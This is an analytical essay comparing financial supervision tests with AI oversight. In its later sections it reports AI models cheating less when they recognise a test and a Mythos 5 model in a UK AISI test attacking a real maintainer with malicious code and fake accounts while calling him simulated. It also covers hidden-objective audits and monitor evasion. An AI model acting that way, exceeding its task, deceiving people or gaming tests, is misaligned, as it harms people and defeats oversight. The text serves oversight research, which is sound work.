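If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject about one accurate model in nine each year. If they rejected only models with ten or more, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would accept more than three quarters of the models with 97% coverage. No threshold in between keeps both errors low, so the Committee divided the results into three zones instead of setting a single threshold.

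| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The supervisor multiplies the capital figure from the bank's model by the number in the last column. In the amber zone, where the model could be good or bad, the bank can give the supervisor more information about it. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may also forbid the bank from using the model.

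The multiplier rises by roughly the amount needed to correct the model. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If gains and losses followed a normal distribution, the bank would have to raise its value at risk by about 13% to cover 99%, which is about the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. Ten exceptions suggest 96% coverage, which would require an increase of about 33%, the same as from 1.50 to 2.00. The Committee acknowledges that extreme losses are more common in real markets than in the normal distribution, so the true correction may be larger.

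Graded penalties let supervisors act on weak evidence. Banning a model for failing a test that one in nine accurate models fails would be unreasonable. Temporarily charging the bank somewhat more capital is easier to justify, because a mistaken charge costs little and the bank can return to the green zone the following year.

More data would also help. Over four years, or 1,000 trading days, supervisors could reject any model with 18 or more exceptions. This rule would reject fewer than 2% of accurate models and accept fewer than 1% of models with 97% coverage. But after four years the bank might have changed both its model and what it trades, much as Waymo changes its cars' software before they have driven far enough to test the previous version.

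Supervisors also run the test on individual trading desks, where it is much more lenient. A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. By the Committee's figures, a desk whose model has only 97% coverage would have 12 or fewer exceptions 96% of the time. So a pass shows only that the desk's model is not extremely bad.

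The calculations also assume that exceptions are independent, but bad days tend to come in clusters, so a model can look excellent for three calm years and then have ten exceptions in one bad month. The test counts exceptions without measuring their size. It also checks predictions for a single day, although the bank needs capital for losses that may build up over a longer period. The Committee considered testing longer periods but decided that the results would probably mean little, because a bank's holdings change too much in the meantime. A good backtest result is therefore strong evidence for a narrow claim about ordinary days, but much weaker evidence that the bank would survive a crisis.

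### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed for six years

Supervisors use stress tests to assess whether a bank could survive a crisis. They devise a severe hypothetical downturn, estimate how much the bank would lose in it and check whether it would have enough capital left. Waiting for real crises would take too long. By the 3/p rule, it would take about 300 years without a failure to support the claim that a bank fails at most once in 100 years.

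Before the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to pass a stress test. The two companies, created by the government but owned by shareholders, buy and guarantee home mortgages. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the test and worked out why it failed.

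A 1992 law created a supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to ensure that the companies could survive ten years of severe stress. OFHEO spent almost a decade designing a stress test. It modelled the stress on a regional slump, using house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 onwards. When the test took effect in 2002, experts called it state of the art. In a paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

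Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters in which it applied. Fannie Mae later had to correct its accounts, and the corrected figures showed that it had only just met the requirement in 2003. In September 2008, a little over two months after the last of those quarters, the government declared both companies insolvent and took them over. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

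OFHEO's model underpredicted mortgage defaults in the crisis, even when Frame and colleagues gave it the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. It predicted that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default within two years. The true figure was four to five times that, about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Because the model had the right prices, the error can't be blamed on the unforeseen fall in house prices, and the model was wrong about how borrowers behave.

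This happened because OFHEO had estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were about 16 times as likely.

Frame and colleagues then reran the test with better models. If OFHEO had merely re-estimated its own model every quarter, the test would have shown a shortage of capital three quarters earlier than the old model did. With extra variables, such as local unemployment and credit scores, the test would have shown the shortage about a year before the takeover. If the scenario had also been as bad as the actual crash, the shortage would have been visible at the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover. These results cover only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages,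 which made up about 75% of the companies' business. Frame and colleagues also chose the extra variables with knowledge of the crash, though OFHEO could have re-estimated its model without that knowledge.

OFHEO's scenario had house prices falling by 11% from their peak, but they actually fell by 18%. Frame and colleagues argue that this explains why the companies failed despite the test, but does not by itself show that the test was bad. A supervisor could choose a scenario so extreme that no company that passed would ever fail, but the companies would then need so much capital that the cost might exceed the benefit. Frame and colleagues do criticise the scenario for having prices rise slightly for the first two and a half years. New mortgages are most likely to default in their early years, so the simulated fall in prices came after much of the risk had passed.

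The crash refuted the claim that companies that passed OFHEO's stress test would not fail, but it did not directly refute the claim that they could survive the test's scenario, because what happened was worse. Anyone with the right data could have checked the default forecasts behind that second claim without waiting for a crash. The model predicted too few defaults even in the good years before 2006. Those errors were small, but they all went in one direction, which was a warning because an unbiased forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low.

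The test also left out all future business and measured only whether the companies could survive losses on the mortgages they already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even the improved version implies that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Policymakers had considered including future mortgages but decided against it, and Congress's auditors advised in 2002 that any assumptions about such mortgages would be speculative.

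### When a published test becomes hard to change

OFHEO had reasons for not changing its model. The law required OFHEO to consult the public on the test, publish it, and make it specific enough for anyone with the data to repeat. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", and the agency printed every equation and parameter in the Federal Register. Any material change would have taken a lot of work. The companies also knew exactly what the test measured and could take on risks that it missed.

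Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were also powerful opponents of their regulator, OFHEO. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its initial budget authorisation for 2005 required it to replace its director before spending the money.

This case complicates the advice to state claims precisely and in advance. OFHEO followed that advice, and the precision helped to keep its test from being updated. But OFHEO did not have to fix the parameters. It could have published a procedure for re-estimating them every year from new data, and a limit on forecast errors beyond which it had to rebuild the model. Outsiders with the data could still have repeated every step. The companies did not release data on individual mortgages at the time, so outsiders had the equations but lacked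 some of the data they needed to check them.

### European banks that passed and then needed rescue

European supervisors soon had a similar experience. In July 2010, 84 of 91 banks, including Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed an EU-wide stress test. Four months later, the Irish government had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of losses at the country's banks. In July 2011, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next test with a capital ratio of 10.4% under stress, more than twice the required 5%. It collapsed in October, and the governments of France, Belgium and Luxembourg had to intervene.

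The 2010 test counted losses on government bonds only if banks held them for trading, but banks planned to hold most of their government bonds to maturity, and those were the bonds that worried investors. Dexia's immediate problem, however, was that lenders stopped renewing the short-term loans it relied on. The test measured whether a bank would have enough capital and did not check whether it could raise enough cash in the short term. The supervisors could truthfully reply that Dexia had passed the test they had set. But the public had taken the result to mean that Dexia was safe, and the supervisors had run the tests largely to provide that reassurance.

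### US stress tests in 2026

The United States has run stress tests of its largest banks since 2009. The 2026 scenario had unemployment rising to 10%, house prices falling by 30% and share prices falling by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimates that the 32 banks in the test would lose nearly $708 billion. Their capital would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% of their risk-weighted assets, and every bank would stay above the required minimum of 4.5%. The fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than in recent years.

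Stress test results normally determine how much additional capital each bank must hold. But in February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to leave these requirements unchanged until 2027, whatever the 2026 results, because it was still asking the public for comments on its models.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against freezing the stress test capital requirements. In his dissent (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*), he wrote that he had opposed public consultation on the models because it "would cause the tests to stagnate", and that the freeze showed this was already happening. He also objected that recent changes to the models had made the test less severe.

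He lost again in September, when the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to ask for comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028, and the Federal Reserve expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, according to 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Banking groups, which sued for more openness in December 2024, say public scrutiny will make the test more accurate. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who now works for the pressure group Better Markets, thinks the test has become too hollow to set capital requirements and would instead use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses.

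The banks have a point, because outsiders cannot easily criticise a secret model. Barr's worry also has a precedent in OFHEO, but the comparison is imperfect. The Federal Reserve does not depend on Congress for its budget, and it will have to publish its models every year, which gives it a regular occasion to revise them. But it must ask for comments before any material change, which will slow it down when markets change quickly. Averaging adds further delay. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from three percentage points to five in one year, its requirement will at first reflect a loss of four.

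Barr's prediction is hard to refute because he gives no date for "stagnate". It would be easier to judge if the Federal Reserve published when it last re-estimated each model and how that model's forecasts of ordinary loan losses compared with actual losses.

### Certificates of sound internal control

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, concerns a claim much closer to the ones companies make about AI oversight. Section 404 requires managers to report every year whether their controls over financial reporting are effective, and in most large companies the auditor must also give an opinion. These controls include rules on who can approve a payment and checks that the accounts match the bank statements. The report must disclose any serious flaw, known as a material weakness.

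An outsider usually can't tell whether a clean report is right. But companies sometimes have to restate their accounts, publishing corrected figures for earlier years, and in some of these cases it also becomes clear that a material weakness existed when the original figures came out. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, collected such cases and checked what the companies had reported at the time. The method resembles a test with planted failures, because the researchers knew that every company in the sample had a weakness to report.

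According to Rice and Weber's (2011) summary of their study, only 32.4% of the companies with weak internal controls had reported a weakness. The others, and their auditors, had stated that the controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness fell over time, so the overall decline in reported weaknesses after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's first years may not mean that controls had improved.

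Companies were less likely to report their internal control weaknesses if they were larger, needed to raise money, used one of the largest audit firms or paid their auditors more for other services. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* found a similar pattern among 56 companies that admitted weaknesses only in amended versions of their reports for 2004. Compared with 344 companies that disclosed weaknesses in their original reports, these companies tended to be larger, to use one of the four biggest audit firms and to pay their auditors relatively more for non-audit work.

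Most clean reports could still be correct, because most companies may have sound controls. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness, 32 of them report it, and no sound company reports one by mistake. Then 968 companies issue clean reports, and 900 of these, or 93%, are true. But an investor who ignored the reports and assumed every company had sound controls would be right 90% of the time, so a clean report raises the investor's confidence by only three percentage points.

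That example applies the figure from restating companies to all companies with weaknesses, and Rice and Weber warn that this may not be valid. Weaknesses that never lead to a restatement may be easier or harder to detect. The study also covered only missed weaknesses, so it cannot show how often sound companies report problems they do not have.

The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a later study in which Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined whether companies faced legal punishment for issuing false clean reports. Their sample was 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted when they restated that they had had material weaknesses all along.

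The companies that had given a warning fared no better than the others, and usually worse. They were about 6% more likely to face action from the Securities and Exchange Commission, 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action, and 15 to 26% more likely to replace their top managers. Rice and colleagues suggest that managers who have reported a weakness cannot later claim that they didn't know about it. The researchers allowed for the size and length of the misstatements, but the companies that gave a warning may have had worse problems that the data did not capture.

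If this explanation is right, an executive who suspects a weakness has a reason not to look too closely. A law that required AI companies to certify their own oversight could create the same incentive. To avoid this, regulators would have to treat an undisclosed weakness more severely than a disclosed one, and check some of the certificates that report no weaknesses.

### What AI oversight would need to copy

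A Basel backtest checks a number over a fixed period and gets a new result every trading day, and the consequences of a bad result are known in advance. OFHEO's test also had numbers and dates, but the event it was meant to predict was rare, and the agency did not update the forecasts. Sarbanes-Oxley reports have a date and a definite claim but no error rate, and the consequences seem to fall on the wrong companies.

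Claims about AI oversight usually have fewer of these features. Neither the Pentagon's principle that AI must be governable nor Article 14 of the EU's AI Act specifies an error rate. After the Kiro outage, Amazon itself decided what the consequence should be. Waymo publishes rates for crashes but not for oversight.

AI oversight has frequent events but lacks a reliable record of which cases went wrong. A coding agent or a customer service system may handle more cases in an hour than a bank has trading days in a year. But nobody records a violation that an AI agent's overseers miss, whereas a bank's loss appears in its accounts whether or not the risk model predicted it.

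A company that claims its overseers miss a forbidden action in at most 1% of an agent's sessions could create such a record by sampling. Each month, investigators from outside the oversight team could pick 250 sessions at random and examine them much more thoroughly than the overseers had time to. The chances of error would then be the same as in the Basel table, so the company could use the same zones. It would carry on if the investigators found up to four misses, might require a person's approval for more of the agent's actions if they found five to nine, and would suspend the agent until it had found the cause if there were ten or more.

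This would work only for harms that a company can tolerate at a rate of 1%. For an agent that runs 100,000 sessions a month, that rate means 1,000 missed violations a month, and testing a much stricter claim would take far more than 250 sessions. The investigators would also overlook some violations, especially if the agent was good at hiding them, so the company would have to plant a few to find out how many the investigators miss.

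The Basel rule on missing data would be the easiest part to copy. A session would count as a miss if its log were missing or too incomplete to reconstruct what the agent did, so the company could not improve its score by keeping worse records.

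## AI systems that may behave differently when tested

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a bank's trading losses do not depend on whether a supervisor is looking at them. A model that behaves well in tests and badly in use has the same test record as one that always behaves well, so we can't tell from the record which of the two we have.

AI systems that may behave differently when tested are a problem for behavioural evaluations, which judge a model only by its outputs and actions. These evaluations are the most common kind of safety test for AI models.

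### What a clean record is worth

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage safety research. We test the model and it passes. Let d be the chance that the test exposes the flaw if the flaw is there, and assume that a model without the flaw always passes. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the model is flawed after all:

P(flaw | pass) = 0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9).

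If a model has a 10% chance of being flawed and the test would expose nine flawed models in ten, a pass lowers that probability to about 1%. If a flawed model can always hide the flaw, a pass leaves the probability at 10%, and the test has no severity in Mayo's sense.

Testers rarely know how likely a flawed model is to hide its flaw during a test. Suppose they think a model has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that a flawed model is equally likely to be one that can always hide the flaw or one that the test would expose nine times in ten. If the model passes once, the probability that it is flawed falls to about 5.8%. More passes cannot lower it below about 5.3%, because they only rule out flawed models that cannot hide the flaw. To lower it further, testers have to find out whether models can hide such flaws.

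The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) acknowledged this difficulty when it tested whether three models from the AI company Anthropic would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage and called this encouraging, but warned that sophisticated models might sabotage research only when confident of success. In UK AISI's later tests of whether models would continue an act of sabotage, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The possibility that models hide this tendency casts more doubt on Opus 4.7's result than on Mythos Preview's, because Mythos Preview showed the tendency in testing.

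### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, as Anthropic asks of its Claude models in its published principles. So we need to know both how often models recognise tests and how much their behaviour changes when they do.

Anthropic has published figures on how often its models treat a safety test as a test and let that shape a real choice. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews the test transcripts, and an AI judge scores whether the model did this. It did so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the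 model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A model that became more honest when it suspected a test could get the same score as one that became more reckless.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models worked in a programming environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without this statement and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

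If an evaluator ran ten independent tests that Fable 5.2 recognised as clearly as this one, the chance of seeing no cheating would be about 48%. With a cheating rate of 34%, it would be under 2%.

The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. The method can also make a model look more consistent than it is, because adding the extra sentence will change little if the model already suspects a test without it. This flaw can't explain the result for Fable 5.1, which cheated in about half the runs even when told it was in a benchmark.

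### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The institute had been testing how well AI models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

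In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI says this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

The institute said its own design choices had partly enabled the incident. According to The Record, it also admitted that the agents had acted "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests have made the company less certain. It did respond to the evidence, but outsiders cannot tell how large the revision was because neither rating has a number attached.

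While attacking, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute did not at first know how far the model had acted on that belief. The institute and Anthropic both published investigations in October.

### What the replays showed

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers for the institute reran the worst case from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about its situation.

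After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluator who relied on the model's answers would have wrongly predicted that it would not attack.

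Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. As with OFHEO's default forecasts, errors that all go in one direction suggest a bias. Such arguments also make oversight harder. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning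 made its actions look legitimate.

The researchers then tested eight models on 100 other simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it did not try.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
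| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The simulated scenarios reproduced Mythos 5's behaviour, so simulation can reveal this kind of failure, at least when testers know what to look for. The table shows zero attacks for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier, while Opus 5.5 held back mostly because an attack would be wrong. By the 3/p rule, 300 runs without an attack support an attack rate of at most 1% in scenarios like these, though the limit should be somewhat higher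 because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios.

Recognising the test may still partly explain Opus 5.5's record. Mythos 5 said in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it said alignment testing 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better training.

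XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why the newer models did better. Researchers could investigate the cause by examining only runs in which a newer model shows no sign of suspecting a test in its written reasoning or internal activity. If the model still refuses to attack in those runs, better training becomes the more likely explanation.

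A test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might behave better when real people are at risk, so its 32% may be too high.

When a model fails a simulated test, developers can offer the excuse that it believed the situation was simulated. The July incident weakens this excuse, because Mythos 5 said its targets were simulated when they were real. OpenAI has reported that its models also show signs of believing they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated.

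### Claims that behavioural tests cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in a May position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, that governments expect behavioural tests to prove more than they can. They accept that these tests can support claims about bias, robustness to specified inputs and the presence of a capability. For example, a model that solves a hard problem in a test is capable of solving it. They deny that the tests can show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive people.

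Herley's asymmetry already applies to these claims of absence, since a flaw may always appear later. A long clean test record shows that a randomly occurring flaw is rare, but it is little evidence against a flaw that a model conceals during tests.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access to a model needed to check the claims that a law or policy calls for and the access that independent testers normally get. At the lowest level of access, testers can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Higher levels add documents, some of the model's internal workings, and finally its full weights and training data.

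They assessed 21 laws, codes and voluntary frameworks by whether independent testers could check the relevant claims. Three were rated red, meaning the check needs access that testers do not have in practice, and 16 amber, meaning special access arrangements could partly close the gap. Singapore's guidelines and testing toolkit did best, with a rating between green and amber, because the toolkit mostly covers claims that behavioural tests can support. The remaining entry, a UN resolution, got no rating.

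The inventory is weaker evidence than the argument behind it. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. The ratings also depend on what they think each law implicitly assumes. For instance, they rate California's SB 53 red, although they say it explicitly requires a report on catastrophic risk and prompt reports of serious incidents. They reason that the risk report means little unless the developer can show, among other things, that its model has no hidden objectives. A developer could reply that it never claimed to have shown this. If that reply is right, the law requires less than Seth and Sankarapu suppose, but the public may also overestimate how much assurance it provides.

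### Evidence from inside the model

The proposed remedy is to give independent testers three kinds of evidence from inside the model. The first comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of a concept, such as deception, in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The second comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace some of those numbers and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The third comes from comparing the model before and after safety training to see whether the relevant internal structure arose during that training.

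In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The practical value of the probes depends on how common deception is. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, they will flag about ten honest responses for every deceptive one. They would therefore be better for choosing responses to inspect more closely than for proving that a particular response is deceptive.

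Seth and Sankarapu do not think these methods are ready to close the gap alone. Several well-known techniques have performed poorly on practical tasks. The simpler parts of their proposal would work on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they describe full activation patching on models with more than 405 billion as an aspiration. They also concede that regulators might replace one weak kind of assurance with another that only looks more scientific. Asking for three kinds of evidence should reduce that risk, provided they do not all share the same weakness.

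A more basic problem is that their pilot scheme leaves out the claims that motivated it. It accepts only claims of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", where X is a behavior, such as refusing to help make a biological weapon, that testers can check on examples they control. "The model has no hidden objective" does not have this form, because no set of examples can settle it. The pilot could show whether independent testers can reproduce internal evidence, which would be useful, but success would not establish that the model has no hidden objective.

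Seth and Sankarapu say governments should ask developers for narrower claims if testers cannot reproduce the internal evidence. They also list findings that would change their minds within two to three years. One is that evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. They would need to define "routinely", but researchers can already run relevant experiments.

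### Planting a hidden objective

Researchers can estimate d by training a model to have a hidden objective and then asking people who do not know the objective to find it. This applies the method of planted failures to AI auditors and is the best reply to the view that testing can never reveal a concealed property.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that rate a model's answers during training, even where users would not want the result. The researchers first taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate even where it did not belong. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it went on to exploit others that it had been taught about but not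 trained to exploit.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective by analysing the model's internals, probing its behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model inputs and read its replies, did not find it.

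Seth and Sankarapu cite this exercise as support for evidence from inside the model. It is weaker support than it seems because the losing team had neither the model's internals nor its training data, so we cannot tell which made the difference. Even if access did not matter and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

A larger study gives a less favourable picture of internal tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. An AI agent then audited the models with different sets of tools. Tools for inspecting the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the models' outputs. Behavioural tests can thus uncover some behaviours that a model denies. This counts against the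 strongest reading of Seth and Sankarapu's position, though a model that denies a behaviour when asked is not necessarily good at suppressing it throughout a test.

In the same study, the agent's success varied greatly with the training method. It found behaviours more easily when the researchers had planted them through invented documents than through examples of the behaviour. If results do not carry over well from one kind of planted behaviour to another, we should be cautious about applying them to objectives that nobody planted.

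Natural objectives may be harder to find than planted ones. A planted objective usually comes from a short, separate stage of training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually across millions of unrelated tasks. The training data may even describe the objective outright. Auditors testing a model with a planted objective also have good reason to suspect that it has one. However, researchers often train their models to deny the planted behaviour, and a natural tendency may come with no such training.

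The difference affects how much a clean audit should reassure us. Suppose audits catch three in four hidden objectives, as in the 2025 exercise, though four teams are far too few to establish that rate. A clean audit would then lower a 10% prior probability of a hidden objective to about 2.7%. If audits are only half as likely to find natural objectives, it would lower that probability only to about 6.5%.

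Mythos 5's behaviour in July is a natural example, because nobody deliberately trained it to attack strangers and call them simulated. Security staff discovered the behaviour from unusual data transfers, and a detailed investigation followed. Auditors could test how well audits work on such tendencies by recording specific predictions before each release, such as "this model will act outside its instructions on long security tasks". Developers would then compare these predictions with what the model does in use, as banks compare predicted losses with actual ones. The tests should also include some models without planted flaws, as in tests of human overseers, to count false alarms.

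### When developers optimise for the test

Even a good test can lose its value once developers start to rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how others will assess them begin to aim at the measure instead of the goal behind it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, applies this to AI oversight. When public test questions end up in training data, for example, a higher score may show only that the model has seen the questions. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included questions from several of the tests used to evaluate it.

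The essay compares the risk to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The company's engineers had written software that recognised an official emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. An AI developer could cheat in the same way, but the essay treats it as a greater concern that a model could learn to do so without anyone intending it. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes a test for deception, the training may remove the deception or teach the model to recognise the test, and the score will improve in either case.

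Evidence from a model's internals has the same weakness. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to produce the right readings on a probe even though the structure behind those readings doesn't affect what the model does in use.

The essay overstates how automatic this process is. It describes models as learning from an evaluation while it is under way, but a model's weights do not normally change during a test. The process depends on the developer using the results in later training or to choose between versions. Developers and regulators can therefore slow it by keeping some tests secret and using them only for final checks.

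A finding can go out of date simply because a new model appears. Four days after peralice wrote that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test, Fable 5.2 did not fit this pattern.

The essay proposes that every major evaluation should expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. It also proposes using several evaluators with different incentives, and regular reviews for warning signs, such as test scores that improve while results in use do not. Its claim that all measures eventually decay cannot be refuted as it stands, because the essay gives no date by which the decay should happen. An expiry date solves this in practice, since the evaluators have to check the measure by a fixed day whether or not it has decayed.

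To check whether an AI system behaves differently when tested, evaluators need something to compare the test with. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, where the cars emitted far more than in the laboratory. Evaluators of AI can similarly examine a random sample of real use to see whether forbidden actions are as rare there as in tests. According to the essay, a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that such monitoring after release is still underdeveloped and gets far fewer resources than testing before release.

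## Written safety arguments and attempts to defeat them

An AI developer trying to show that a model is safe usually has many pieces of evidence, none of which is enough alone. It can combine them in a safety case, a written argument that the model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to 1965, for the nuclear industry. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that its plant meets it. The practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies.

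A written safety case is easier to refute than a bare claim of safety because its authors have to state their auxiliary assumptions before anything goes wrong. Critics can attack each assumption separately, and it is harder for the authors to invent excuses later.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top-level claim. Its authors usually divide that claim into smaller ones until they reach claims that evidence can support. They also have to argue that the evidence supports those claims.

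Suppose the makers of the surveillance drone claim that at most one boundary crossing in 100 lasts more than 30 seconds. Their evidence is that the drone returned within 30 seconds in all 300 staged crossings. Their argument is that the staged crossings were similar enough to real ones for the result to carry over.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, breaks a step of the case. A critic might attack the conclusion directly, with flight records showing that 12 of 200 unplanned crossings lasted more than 30 seconds. The critic could also attack the evidence by showing that the radar lost the drone during 40 of the staged crossings, so nobody knows how long those lasted. Or the critic could accept all 300 results and attack the step from the evidence to the conclusion, because every staged crossing was in calm weather and the claim covers winds up to 40 km/h.

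*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. The flight records are a rebutting defeater because they suggest that the claim about the drone is false. The faulty radar and the calm weather are undercutting defeaters because they only remove a reason to think the claim is true.

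### Looking for reasons to doubt

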